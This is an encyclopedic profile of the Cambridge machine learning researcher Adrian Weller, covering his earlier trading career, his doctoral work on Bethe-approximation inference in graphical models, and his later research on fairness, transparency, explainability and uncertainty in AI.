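# Adrian Weller: from finance to machine learning research and AI policy

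## Who is Adrian Weller, and what did he do before he became a researcher?

Adrian Weller is a Director of Research in machine learning at the University of Cambridge. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. Much of Weller's work concerns trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make these systems fair, explainable, robust, private and able to indicate how uncertain their outputs are. He came to the field late, having worked in finance before his doctorate at Columbia University in New York, which he finished in 2014. Profiles that name his earlier employers list two investment banks and a hedge fund.

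Weller (2026) lists his posts as of July 2026 in *Adrian Weller*, his page on his Cambridge research group's website. He holds a Turing AI Fellowship, a UK public research grant, for trustworthy machine learning. He is head of Safe and Ethical AI at The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He also directs the Trust and Society programme at a Cambridge-based centre that studies AI's effects on society, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). He is a fellow of Sidney Sussex College, and in 2024 he was one of four program chairs of the International Conference on Machine Learning, among the largest conferences in the field.

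Weller has also worked for government and Parliament, including as a specialist adviser to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. In the debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024), a speaker for the committee called him and his fellow adviser, Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow, "invaluable".

In June 2022 Weller became a Member of the Order of the British Empire (MBE), a British state honour, for services to digital innovation. His laboratory at Cambridge, the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, announced the award with that citation. NLCS, a London school where he is a governor, published a longer notice, *Governor Adrian Weller receives MBE* (2022). In it, Weller credits colleagues at Cambridge, the Turing Institute and elsewhere, and says he hopes to draw more people into building "trustworthy technologies which benefit individuals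 and society".

### Timeline

His years before 2014 are harder to date than those after. His research group's website at the University of Cambridge lists his degrees without dates and gives the month he arrived there. DeepAI's *Adrian Weller*, an entry on an AI website, has the most complete set of dates but cites no sources. AI Speakers Agency's *Adrian Weller*, from a firm that books speakers for events, gives some of the same years, also without sources. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Adrian Weller*, a copy of an early biography, separately supports the year of his doctorate. The best guides to his later changes of title are dated announcements such as EasyChair's *XAI-FIN-2023* (2023), the call for papers for a workshop he co-chaired.

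| Date | Degree, post or honour | The institution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | BA in mathematics, Trinity College | A college of the University of Cambridge | University of Cambridge |
| 1991–1995 | Trader and desk head, Goldman Sachs | A New York investment bank | DeepAI |
| 1995–1999 | Trader, Salomon Brothers | A New York investment bank with a large bond business | DeepAI |
| 1999–2004 | Managing director, Citadel | A US hedge fund | DeepAI; AI Speakers Agency |
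| Undated | MSc in computer science, Columbia | A private university in New York | University of Cambridge |
| 2008–2014 | PhD in computer science, Columbia | As above | DeepAI; Lifeboat Foundation for 2014 |
| October 2014 | Researcher in the machine learning group, Cambridge | Part of the Department of Engineering | University of Cambridge |
| From 2016 | Turing Fellow | The Alan Turing Institute, which dates from 2015 | DeepAI |
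| From 2016 | Senior research fellow, CFI | The Cambridge-based centre on AI and society | DeepAI |
| From 2017 | David MacKay Newton Research Fellow, Darwin College | A Cambridge college for graduate students | DeepAI |
| From 2018 | Programme Director for AI | The Alan Turing Institute | DeepAI |
| June 2022 | MBE | A state honour | NLCS |
| By late 2023 | Director of Research at Cambridge; head of Safe and Ethical AI | Cambridge and The Alan Turing Institute | EasyChair |
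| Current in 2026 | Turing AI Fellowship | A UK public research grant | Weller |

### The Turing titles

Several of these entries are named after the mathematician Alan Turing and are easy to confuse. The Turing AI Fellowship is a publicly funded grant for one person's research. A Turing Fellow is affiliated with The Alan Turing Institute but does not necessarily hold that grant. Weller was formerly the Institute's Programme Director for AI.

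He was a Turing Fellow and the Programme Director at the same time, which helps explain the confusion. The notice for his Hay Festival talk, Weller (2019), in *Cambridge Series 9*, gives both titles in one sentence, as does his biography at Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative. A more recent Cambridge biography, ai@cam's *Adrian Weller*, says he holds a Turing AI Fellowship, which is a grant, and now heads Safe and Ethical AI at the Institute. A reader comparing the two biographies could easily take "Turing Fellow" and "Turing AI Fellow" to be the same title.

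Weller writes on his own page that he "previously served" as Programme Director, but he gives no end date. The listing for The Alan Turing Institute's podcast of 10 March 2023, *AI in the financial sector* (2023), still describes him as Programme Director. EasyChair's call for the workshop that November, with papers due on 6 October, describes him as head of Safe and Ethical AI. He probably changed roles between the two announcements, though a one-line description can leave out a title.

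Many pages still give Weller's old title, Programme Director. These include his profile at the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge body that he advises, and *Adrian Weller*, the page from his own college, Sidney Sussex. A second booking agency, All American Speakers, kept the old title when it updated its *Adrian Weller Biography* on 27 October 2026. Where such a page conflicts with Weller's own, his is more reliable.

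### Mathematics, then trading

Weller's first degree was in mathematics, at Trinity College, Cambridge. AI Speakers Agency also lists an MA, which Cambridge BA graduates can take some years later without further study or examination.

According to DeepAI, he then worked at Goldman Sachs from 1991 to 1995 as a trader and head of a desk, a team that trades one kind of product. The head of a desk is responsible for its profits and for how much it could lose. According to AI Speakers Agency, his field there was fixed-income derivatives. Fixed income means bonds and other debts that pay interest on a set schedule, and a derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. In an interest-rate swap, for example, a company with a floating-rate loan agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate, and the bank pays it the floating rate in return. The bank's trader must set the fixed rate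 at the start, and the contract then gains or loses value whenever interest rates move. Much of the trader's work is estimating what the contract is worth across the many paths rates could take, then buying or selling other instruments so that gains and losses roughly cancel.

Weller spent the next four years at Salomon Brothers, in what AI Speakers Agency describes as fixed-income proprietary trading. A proprietary trader has no customers and trades with the firm's own capital. One common approach is to find two bonds that promise nearly the same payments, buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The firm makes money if the price gap closes and loses money if it widens. Because such gaps are usually small, the positions have to be large to be worth holding.

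From 1999 to 2004 he was a managing director at Citadel, a hedge fund. Hedge funds are private firms that pool money from institutions and wealthy people and have wide freedom in how they invest it. Managing director is a senior rank in American finance, but many people in one firm can hold it, so the title does not mean that he ran Citadel. Neither DeepAI nor the agency describes what he did there. Citadel's US fixed-income business stood at $20 billion by April 2008, according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel nabs another JPMorgan exec* (2008), though that was four years after Weller's reported departure.

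Weller undoubtedly held senior jobs in finance. He himself writes of "senior positions in finance", and the biographies at ai@cam and Sidney Sussex College use the phrase "senior roles in finance". The Bennett School of Public Policy's page *Dr Adrian Weller*, stored in May 2026, has nearly the same wording. None of these sources names a firm or gives a year.

The evidence for the names of the firms is weaker. AI Speakers Agency makes at least one clear mistake, giving his Cambridge rank as "Director of Institutional Research", a different occupation that involves compiling statistics about one's own university. All American Speakers names the same three employers but gives no dates, and warns that a listing does not imply the speaker's endorsement. The three profiles may share a source, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

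DeepAI's entry cites no sources, but it reads like a compressed CV and gives no date later than 2018, so it is probably based on a CV or profile from around then. Its dates are consistent with the other evidence available. Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the early biography also dates the PhD to 2014, and the Hay Festival notice confirms that he was Programme Director by 2019. DeepAI has him starting at Cambridge in 2015, while the university gives October 2014, but DeepAI may have been dating his senior research fellowship rather than his arrival. The three employers are therefore very likely right and the years roughly right, but Weller has not confirmed either on his own page.

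### Between Citadel and the doctorate

The two profiles differ on what came next. AI Speakers Agency says Weller left trading in 2004 and returned to university for a PhD at Columbia, while DeepAI says he began the PhD in 2008. Both years could be correct if the agency compressed several years into one sentence, but that leaves the four years in between unexplained.

The Columbia MSc accounts for at most some of the years between 2004 and 2008, since a full-time master's degree in computer science normally takes one or two years. The University of Cambridge places the MSc before the PhD, so Weller may have returned to study during that time. But American universities also award master's degrees partway through a doctorate, so without a date, the MSc could instead belong to the period after 2008. The public record does not show what Weller did for at least two of those four years, and possibly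 all of them.

Neither booking agency says why he left finance either, and his Cambridge biographies mention both his finance jobs and his research without explaining the change.

### Finance in his later work

Weller remained interested in finance. An early biography at the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment describes his research as mostly on graphical models, the topic of his doctorate, and lists finance first among his other interests. He still includes finance in his list of interests today.

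On 1 March 2017 the Turing Institute hosted a one-day workshop on algorithmic trading, in which computers decide on and carry out trades, sometimes within milliseconds. Weller counts it among the events he co-organised, though the description by the Newton Gateway to Mathematics, which ran the event, does not mention him. The workshop's central question was how a market in which computers trade against other computers differs from one with human traders. Topics included "flash crashes", when prices plunge and recover within minutes, and feedback between algorithms, in which one program's selling pushes a price down and the fall prompts other programs to sell, lowering it further. Regulators, academics and traders took part. In *High-Frequency Cross-Market Trading*, Dobrev (2017) presented work from the US Federal Reserve Board on measuring very fast trading that spans several markets.

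Weller co-chaired workshops on explainable AI in finance on 2 November 2022 and 27 November 2023, both attached to a conference on AI in finance in New York. Explainable AI is the study of methods for showing why a model produced a given output. The call for the first workshop, Toni (2022), in *ACM ICAIF 2022 Workshop on Explainable AI in Finance (XAIFIN2022)*, gives two reasons for studying it. The first is that a financial crisis could result if large firms automate a substantial share of their trades and nobody understands what drives the decisions. The second is that consumers have legal claims to an explanation. US lenders must give reasons when they deny someone credit, and EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about automated decisions.

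A regulator watching a market wants to know how a model will behave under new conditions, while a refused applicant wants to know what counted against their application, so a method that helps the applicant may be of little use to the regulator. Toni, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and one of Weller's co-chairs, acknowledged that the industry had no agreed view of which techniques suited which use, or whether the existing ones were good enough. Staff from the Bank of England and J.P. Morgan also co-chaired both workshops. The 2023 call keeps the earlier list of topics and adds the difficulty of explaining large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

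Between the two workshops, Weller appeared on the Turing Institute's podcast with Kate Platonova, then HSBC's chief data analytics officer, to discuss how financial services use AI. In 2025 he co-authored a paper in *AI and Ethics* on a pilot scheme for certifying AI systems in the financial industry.

On his page, Weller also describes himself as an angel investor, someone who puts personal money into young companies, usually in return for a share of them. He does not name the companies, and readers weighing his advice on AI policy might reasonably want to know whether any of them sell AI. The usual place to check is a public register of interests. Weller sat on the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body whose members declared their interests. In the November 2022 register, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI Advisory Board* (2022), Jack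 Clark declares his shares in the AI company Anthropic. Weller has no entry in that register, but he had already left the board, since he is missing from the membership list that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2022) published in April 2022. The register is therefore no evidence about his holdings either way.

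## What did his doctoral work at Columbia show?

Weller's doctorate was about computing with probability models that have too many possible states to check one at a time. His main results concern the Bethe approximation, a shortcut from 1930s physics that is still widely used. He and his co-authors found a way to compute the Bethe estimate to any chosen accuracy. He also gave a short new proof that the estimate is never too high for one important class of models.

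His adviser was Tony Jebara, a machine learning researcher at Columbia. Jebara also sat on the thesis committee, along with the computer scientist Al Aho, Maria Chudnovsky, David Sontag and Amir Globerson. Part of the thesis depends on a theorem about graphs that Chudnovsky, a mathematician, helped prove. Sontag and Globerson had both published on the kind of computation Weller studied.

### Chords from audio

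Weller's first published work at Columbia was *Structured Prediction Models for Chord Transcription of Music Audio* (2009), written with Jebara and Dan Ellis, who worked on audio at Columbia's LabROSA. A chord transcriber takes a recording and labels each moment with a chord, such as C major. LabROSA's existing system used a hidden Markov model, which learns how each chord tends to sound and how often one chord follows another. Weller and colleagues replaced it with a method that learns to score the correct chord sequence above incorrect ones. Accuracy rose significantly, and rose again when the program could use the audio just after each moment, though audio from just before did not help.

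LabROSA used chord labels for 180 Beatles tracks as its data. According to Weller's thesis, the combined system was the best overall entry that year in MIREX, an open competition in analysing music by computer. The following year, Ellis and Weller (2010) described four more entries in *The 2010 LabROSA Chord Recognition System*. For one version, they shifted the training music through all twelve transpositions to give the program more examples of rare chords.

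### Graphical models and inference

Choosing the best chord sequence as a whole, rather than one chord at a time, is an example of inference in a structured model. Weller's thesis, *Methods for Inference in Graphical Models* (2014), deals with such problems in general. A graphical model is a probability distribution over many variables, written as a product of factors that each involve only a few of them.

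In a model for restoring a noisy black-and-white photograph, each pixel of the original is a variable with two possible values. Each pixel has a factor that favours its colour in the noisy copy, and each pair of neighbouring pixels has a factor that favours matching colours. Multiplying all the factors gives the weight of a candidate picture. Dividing this weight by the sum of the weights of all possible pictures gives the candidate's probability. That sum is the partition function, usually written Z.

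Inference means computing something from such a model, and Weller works on three kinds. The first is finding the most likely configuration, which here is the best guess at the original picture. The second is finding marginal probabilities, the probabilities of some variables regardless of the rest. For example, a medical system might know a patient's temperature and blood pressure and need the probability of each disease. The third is computing the partition function itself. A marginal probability is a ratio of two such sums, so a method for one of the last two problems often helps with the other.

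All three are hard because the number of configurations doubles with each added two-valued variable, so fifty variables have more than a quadrillion. Finding the most likely configuration is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case would also solve a vast family of problems for which nobody has found one. Even approximating either that configuration or the marginal probabilities is NP-hard. Computing the partition function is at least as hard as a whole class of counting problems.

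A model can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a factor. If the graph has no cycles, however, all three problems can be solved quickly. The thesis mostly concerns binary pairwise models, in which every variable has two possible values and no factor involves more than two variables. A link is attractive if it favours equal values and repulsive if it favours different ones. In an attractive model, such as the one for the photograph, every link is attractive. For these models, a technique called graph cuts finds the most likely configuration quickly, but the partition function remains hard to compute.

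### The most likely configuration

Weller's first results build on a method that turns the search for the most likely configuration into a graph problem. Jebara introduced it in a 2009 conference paper and later posted the paper online as *MAP Estimation, Message Passing, and Perfect Graphs* (2012). *Message-passing for Maximum Weight Independent Set* (2008) contains a separate version of the method.

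The method creates a new graph with one node for every possible setting of every factor. A factor on two binary variables A and B has four settings, so it gets four nodes. Each node's weight is the logarithm of the factor's value at that setting, shifted so that the lowest is zero. An edge joins two nodes if their settings contradict each other, for instance if one has A = 0 and the other has A = 1. A stable set is a group of nodes with no edges among them, so its settings do not conflict. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying factors, so the stable set with the greatest total weight gives the most likely configuration.

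Finding the heaviest stable set is also NP-hard in general, but it can be done efficiently when the graph is perfect. A graph is perfect if the number of colours needed to give neighbouring nodes different colours equals the size of the largest group of mutual neighbours, both in the graph and in whatever remains after deleting any set of its nodes. Chudnovsky and three colleagues proved in 2006 that a graph is imperfect only if it or its complement contains an "odd hole", a cycle of an odd number of nodes, at least five, with no other edges between them.

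Weller used that theorem to work out which binary pairwise models lead to a perfect graph however strong their factors are. He first divided a model into blocks, the largest pieces that stay connected whichever single variable one removes. Chudnovsky supplied the proof that he could treat each block separately, and he calls it shorter and neater than the original. The method works if every block either has no "frustrated" cycle, meaning a cycle with an odd number of repulsive links, or consists entirely of frustrated triangles that share one link. No configuration can satisfy every link of a frustrated cycle. Attractive models have no repulsive links, so they always qualify.

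This result does more to show the limits of one technique than to extend what computers can solve. Weller at first believed that no other method could automatically handle a model containing many of these blocks in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size). Sontag then pointed out that a known form of linear programming solves all such models, and others. In the published version, *On MAP Inference by MWSS on Perfect Graphs* (2013), Weller and Jebara acknowledge that their method is usually not the fastest where another exact method exists.

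### The Bethe approximation

Most of the thesis is about estimating the partition function, Z, starting from its exact relation to free energy. The energy of a configuration is minus the logarithm of its weight. The free energy of a probability distribution is its average energy minus its entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. The true distribution has the lowest free energy, which equals −log Z. But searching over all distributions is infeasible, since each one assigns a probability to every configuration.

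The physicist Hans Bethe published a simplification in 1935. It replaces the entropy with one built from single variables and pairs: add up the entropies of the individual variables, then for each link subtract the amount that knowing one variable reveals about the other. It also relaxes the search. The probabilities on two links that meet at a variable must agree about that variable, but no single distribution over all the variables has to produce them. The Bethe free energy is

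F = E − S_B,

where E is the average energy and S_B the Bethe entropy. Its lowest value is −log Z_B, which defines the Bethe estimate Z_B. The estimate is exact when the graph has no cycles.

A triangle is the smallest graph on which it can go wrong. Suppose three variables each take the value +1 or −1, the convention in physics and in recent work such as *Adaptive Variational Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025). Each link has coupling K, so it multiplies a configuration's weight by e^K if its two variables agree and by e^(−K) if they differ. In two of the eight configurations all three variables agree, giving a weight of e^(3K). In the other six one variable is the odd one out, and the weight is e^(−K). For K = 1 the partition function is

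Z = 2e³ + 6e⁻¹ = (2 cosh 1)³ + (2 sinh 1)³ ≈ 42.38.

For the Bethe estimate, symmetry makes each variable equally likely to be +1 or −1. The only unknown is a, the probability that two linked variables agree. The free energy becomes

F = −3K(2a − 1) − 3H(a), with H(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a).

It is lowest at a = 1/(1 + e^(−2K)), which gives Z_B = (2 cosh K)³. For K = 1 that is about 29.39, or 31% too low. The probability of agreement is also too low, at 0.88 instead of 0.97.

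The formula (2 cosh K)³ would be right if the three links could agree or disagree independently, but in a triangle they cannot. If A differs from B and B differs from C, A and C must be equal, because there are only two values. With K = −1 every link is repulsive, and the largest term in the Bethe estimate comes from all three links disagreeing, which is impossible. The estimate is still 29.39, while the true value has fallen to 16.41. The Bethe estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and in this example the sign of K determines which.

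### Reaching the Bethe optimum

People usually compute the Bethe estimate with loopy belief propagation, an algorithm in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange messages about their probable values. It is often fast and accurate, but it can stop at a point that is not the true minimum of F, or never settle. In those cases, researchers could not tell whether the algorithm or the approximation caused the problem.

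Weller and Jebara's alternative searches a grid. A known formula gives the best probabilities for the links once each variable's probability of taking the value 1 is set, so a model with n variables leaves only n numbers to find. The method first rules out regions near 0 and 1, where the slope of F becomes infinite, then calculates how steep F can be in the remaining region. That limit determines a grid spacing that guarantees, for any chosen ε, at least one grid point where F is within ε of its minimum. Finding the best grid point then means finding the most likely configuration when each variable can take any of its grid values.

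That last step is NP-hard in general, but Weller shows that in attractive models, raising one variable's probability never increases the penalty for raising another's. This property, called submodularity, lets graph cuts find the best grid point exactly. Checking every configuration would take exponential time, but this method's running time is polynomial, at most proportional to n³m³W³/ε³, where m is the number of links and W is the strength of the strongest link. Doubling both the variables and the links could therefore multiply the time by 64.

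The first version, *Bethe Bounds and Approximating the Global Optimum* (2013), used limits on the curvature of F and ran in polynomial time only if no variable had too many links. In *Approximating the Bethe partition function* (2014), Weller and Jebara removed that restriction by using the slope of F instead, which usually also allows a much coarser grid.

Weller tested the method on a simulated power network, aiming to predict which transformers would fail. The real data were sensitive, so he generated one artificial network of 55 transformers with an average of two links each. A failure could spread along any link, which made the model attractive. Belief propagation did not converge, even from several starting points and with several settings. The grid method, with ε = 1, gave failure probabilities with an average error of 0.003. Its error in log Z was 0.26, a factor of about 1.3 in Z.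 The test shows that the Bethe approximation can be good where belief propagation fails, but it was a single synthetic example. It was also fairly easy, because a connected network with so few links has few cycles, and the Bethe approximation is exact when there are none.

The accuracy guarantee applies to the Bethe estimate, not the true partition function. *On the Convexity and Reliability of the Bethe Free Energy Approximation* (2024) also warns that even the true minimum of F may give poor answers, and describes the grid scheme as efficient "at least, in theory".

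### Where the errors come from

With Sontag, Jebara and Kui Tang, a colleague in Jebara's laboratory, Weller also studied the two halves of Bethe's simplification separately. The entropy causes errors in attractive models with many links. Suppose every variable has d links of equal strength and no bias of its own, so that its true probability of being 1 is one half. Weller measures a link's strength by W, which is four times the K of the triangle. Once W exceeds 2 log(d/(d − 2)), one half is no longer a minimum of F, and the Bethe probabilities move quickly towards 0 or 1. For five variables all linked to each other, this happens at about W = 1.39. The estimate of Z is less affected, and even with very strong links it is too low by a factor of only about two.

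In models with both kinds of link, the looser consistency rule matters more. The team generated random models of ten variables, each linked to all the others, with 100 models at each setting. Requiring the probabilities to be consistent around every cycle greatly reduced the errors. However, in a triangle with two strong attractive links and one weak one, this requirement improved the probabilities but made the estimate of Z worse, because the errors from the two simplifications had partly cancelled out.

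### Clamping

Clamping a variable means fixing it to each of its values in turn, solving the smaller models and adding the results. This doesn't change the true partition function, since it only splits one sum into two, but it can substantially change the Bethe estimate, because a clamped variable no longer forms part of any cycle.

Weller and Jebara (2014), in *Clamping Variables and Approximate Inference*, proved that in an attractive binary pairwise model, clamping any variable can only raise the Bethe estimate or leave it unchanged. Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the Bethe estimates with the variable fixed at 0 and at 1. Now hold its probability of being 1 at some value q, and let L(q) be the best value of −F that is still possible. The difficult step is to show that L(q) − H(q) is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between its two ends. It follows that

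L(q) ≤ (1 − q) log Z₀ + q log Z₁ + H(q).

The right-hand side is at most log(Z₀ + Z₁) for every q. Since log Z_B is the maximum of L(q), Z_B is at most Z₀ + Z₁.

The proof that Bethe never overestimates an attractive model then takes a few lines. Variables are clamped until no cycles remain. No step lowers the estimate, and the final estimate is exact, so the original cannot have been above the true value. Nicholas Ruozzi had proved this in 2012 by a different method, which also covers factors on more than two variables. Weller and Jebara presented their proof as a talk at NIPS 2014, a leading machine learning conference. *Belief Propagation, Bethe Approximation and Polynomials* (2017) added further conditions under which Bethe is a lower bound.

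In the triangle, clamping one variable leaves a chain of two, where Bethe is exact. With K = 1 each half comes to 21.19.

| | K = 1 (attractive) | K = −1 (repulsive) |
|---|---|---|
| True partition function | 42.38 | 16.41 |
| Bethe estimate | 29.39 | 29.39 |
| Bethe estimate after clamping one variable | 42.38 | 16.41 |

With repulsive links, clamping still corrects the estimate, but by lowering it, so the theorem does not apply. Weller has a weaker guarantee for any binary pairwise model. If removing k variables would leave no cycles, the Bethe estimate is at least Z divided by 2^k. For a triangle, k is 1, so the estimate is at least half the true value.

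He tested clamping on random models with ten variables and every pair linked, ten variables and a 50% chance of a link between each pair, or 50 variables and a 10% chance. The maximum link strength ranged from 2 to 16, with 100 models at each setting. He compared the ordinary Bethe estimate and the estimate from clamping a single variable against exact calculations. The simple rule of clamping the variable with the greatest total link strength worked well.

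Weller plots the errors but doesn't tabulate them. The improvement was greatest in attractive models whose individual variables were only weakly biased toward 0 or 1. This makes sense because strong links put nearly all the probability on two configurations, all 0 and all 1, and the ordinary Bethe optimum is close to just one of them, while clamping counts both. The benefit shrank somewhat in the larger models, as expected when only one variable in 50 is fixed. Solving the two smaller models that clamping produces took the same order of magnitude of time as solving the original.

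In a few attractive models, clamping a badly chosen variable seemed to worsen the estimate, which the theorem rules out. Spot checks showed that the optimisation program had missed the true Bethe minimum. In some models with repulsive links, however, clamping does worsen the estimate, and Weller gives a four-variable example in which this happens whichever variable is clamped. He also suggested that clamping might always improve the tree-reweighted approximation, an alternative method whose estimate is never too low. He returned to the question after leaving Columbia, in *Clamping Improves TRW and Mean Field Approximations* (2015).

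## How did his research at Cambridge turn to trustworthy machine learning?

Weller joined Cambridge's machine learning group in October 2014 as a specialist in inference, and for two years published almost entirely on that subject. By 2018, while continuing his technical research, he was also working on fairness, explanation and privacy, the topics for which he later won the Turing AI Fellowship.

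### From inference to fairness

His adviser in the group was Zoubin Ghahramani, a specialist in probabilistic machine learning, according to the early biography at the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, lists seven by Weller for 2015 and 2016, all on inference. Several concern linear programming relaxations, which replace the search for the most likely configuration with an easier problem. Its answer can be fractional, with a variable set halfway between 0 and 1, so Weller and his co-authors studied for which models this cannot happen. He wrote two of these papers with Sontag, who had told him during his doctorate what linear programming could do.

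*Lost Relatives of the Gumbel Trick* (2017), which Weller wrote with Ghahramani and two others, links two problems from his thesis. The trick adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of every configuration's weight, then finds the configuration with the highest total. That configuration is an exact random sample from the model. If the noise averages zero, the highest total, averaged over many repeats, is log Z. But there are too many configurations to give each its own noise, so practical versions add noise to small groups of variables and are no longer exact. Balog and colleagues showed that the trick is one of a family of methods, some of which give new upper and lower bounds on log Z.

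The events Weller helped to run turned to the social effects of algorithms before his papers did. In 2015 he co-organised a symposium on the societal impact of algorithms, and in 2016 another on machine learning and the law. He took up his posts at CFI and the Turing Institute around 2016. In an interview for the University of Cambridge's *In tech we trust* (2018), he connected his concern with trust to his years in trading. He said computers had made markets more responsive, but he took the flash crash of May 2010 as a warning that AI agents "may interact in ways that are hard to predict".

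His first fairness paper was *The case for process fairness in learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016), presented at the law symposium in December 2016. Process fairness concerns how a model decides, including whether it should use a given input at all, whereas much technical work on fairness compares outcomes, such as whether a model approves loans at similar rates for men and women. A model that predicts reoffending might treat two groups equally and still rely on the criminal records of a defendant's parents, which many people would call unfair. The same four authors followed this with a full conference paper in 2018.

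Checking whether a model treats racial groups equally requires knowing people's race, which many people would rather not tell a lender or an employer. Deleting race from the data does not guarantee equal treatment, because other details, such as a postcode, may reveal it. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) proposed encrypting attributes such as race, so that a company could train a fair model or have one checked without seeing them.

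Adel (2019) wrote *One-network Adversarial Fairness* with Weller, Isabel Valera and Ghahramani, who had also joined this work. The paper shows how to adapt an existing classifier by adding one layer. The new layer learns to keep whatever helps the prediction while hiding the sensitive attribute from an adversary that tries to recover it. The method also measures how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in fairness.

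### What transparency is for

People often call for AI systems to be transparent without saying what they want to learn or why. In *Challenges for Transparency* (2017), Weller argued that "transparency" covers several aims, some of which conflict with other things people value. He later extended the paper into a book chapter, *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges* (2019). He lists eight uses of transparency and distinguishes between the developer who builds a system, the deployer who owns and releases it, and the user.

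| Who receives the information | What it is for | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Debugging or improving the system | Society broadly |
| User | Getting a general sense of the system and predicting what it will do | Society broadly |
| The public | Understanding its strengths and limits | Society broadly |
| User | Checking or challenging one decision, such as a refusal of credit | Society broadly |
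| Expert, such as a regulator | Tracing what happened after a failure and deciding who is liable | Society broadly |
| Not specified | Monitoring and testing safety | Society broadly |
| User | Feeling comfortable enough to keep using the system | Deployer |
| User | Taking some action, such as buying a product | Deployer |

The first six uses are beneficial only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives a true understanding and leaves out nothing important. The last two benefit the deployer but may not benefit the user. In those cases, even a faithful explanation can work against the user, because the deployer can choose the most persuasive of many true explanations.

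Weller illustrates the danger with a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in. When they said they were in a rush, 94% did. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93%. Weller worries that a company could soothe its users with a similarly empty explanation. However, those requests were for only a few copies. When Langer's team asked to copy more pages, the empty reason worked no better than none, and a refused mortgage is surely more like the larger request.

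He also doubts that publishing everything is always best. One of his examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend and can influence parole decisions. Weller thinks a prisoner should at least be able to find out why the system made its prediction. But publishing all the code and data could help people game the system, discourage companies from developing better ones and expose personal information.

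His most surprising example comes from road traffic. Six cars cross a town by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where every car adds 10 units of delay for all the cars on it, and a long stretch, where the delay is 50 plus 1 for every car. Three cars take each route, so each car's delay is

10 × 3 + 50 + 3 = 83.

Then everyone learns of a link road that joins the two narrow stretches and has a delay of 10 plus 1 per car. Two cars switch to it, which puts four cars on each narrow stretch. A car on either old route now takes 40 + 52 = 92, and a car using the link takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Every driver's trip takes longer than before, but no driver can shorten it by changing route alone.

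The example, a case of Braess' paradox, shows that accurate information can do harm. It doesn't help much in estimating how often openness about AI would do harm, because an explanation often doesn't give people a new option the way learning of a road does for drivers.

Weller argues that the main goal for self-driving cars is safety and that transparency is only one means to it. If a car passes tests like those for aircraft autopilots and accidents are extremely rare in practice, it may make sense to use it without fully understanding it. Another of his examples shows why passing tests is not enough. An image classifier might reliably tell wolves from huskies in its test pictures by looking for snow in the background, then fail on a husky in the snow. An explanation showing which part of the picture it used could expose the problem before anyone relied on the classifier.

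Weller leaves open how to measure whether an explanation is any good. If a program highlights the part of a photograph that led a classifier to answer "beagle", it should include the dog's legs only if the classifier used them. A person's opinion of what matters in the picture therefore can't show whether the highlighting is right. To test whether someone understands a whole system, he suggests asking them to explain it to a newcomer and then testing the newcomer. He returned to measurement in a 2018 lecture, *Trust Transparency and AI*, where he called for "reliable measures of justified trustworthiness".

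### Who receives explanations in practice

Weller then helped to study how organisations used explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which he wrote with nine others, drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped such tools would help them debug models, notice when incoming data had changed, pass internal audits and answer customers' complaints. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how explanations had been used where they worked.

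The main users of the explanations were engineers checking their own models. Six of the eight deployments listed in the paper used feature importance, a score for how much each input contributed to a prediction. Machine learning engineers received the explanations in five of the eight, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. None of the deployments gave explanations to the people affected by the decisions, such as borrowers or patients.

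The interviewees gave several reasons. Explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern in its data. Engineers found these conflicts useful, but companies did not want to show them to customers. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and others might have let an outsider reconstruct private data. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for, and in some, explainability had become a formality to satisfy executives.

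The interviews support Weller's claim that developers and users need different things, since an explanation that helped an engineer could be unsuitable for a customer. They give less support to his worry about soothing explanations, because most of these organisations showed users no explanations at all. But the sample was not representative. Most of the organisations describing their deployments belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance on responsible AI, and about half the people interviewed in that group were scientists or engineers. The interviews did not include the people whom the models judged.

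For *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), Bhatt, Weller and two colleagues tried to broaden the discussion by bringing academics, lawyers, policymakers and people from industry together for a day to agree on a shared vocabulary and compare cases.

Later researchers reached similar conclusions. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) recommends that designers decide whom an explanation is for before choosing a technique, and adds that people within one group can want different things. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) warns that companies can use disclosure to win trust they have not earned, and that even well-meaning companies can confuse users with too much information. Neither paper measures how often these problems occur. A developer can also make explanations misleading by training an unfair model so that common explanation methods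 fail to reveal the unfairness.

### Showing uncertainty

Another way to help someone decide how far to rely on a model is to show how uncertain its answers are. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tested this with 120 people in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*. They used conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single best answer with a set of possible answers, sized so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. A doctor might see three possible diagnoses instead of one, and a longer list would signal a harder case.

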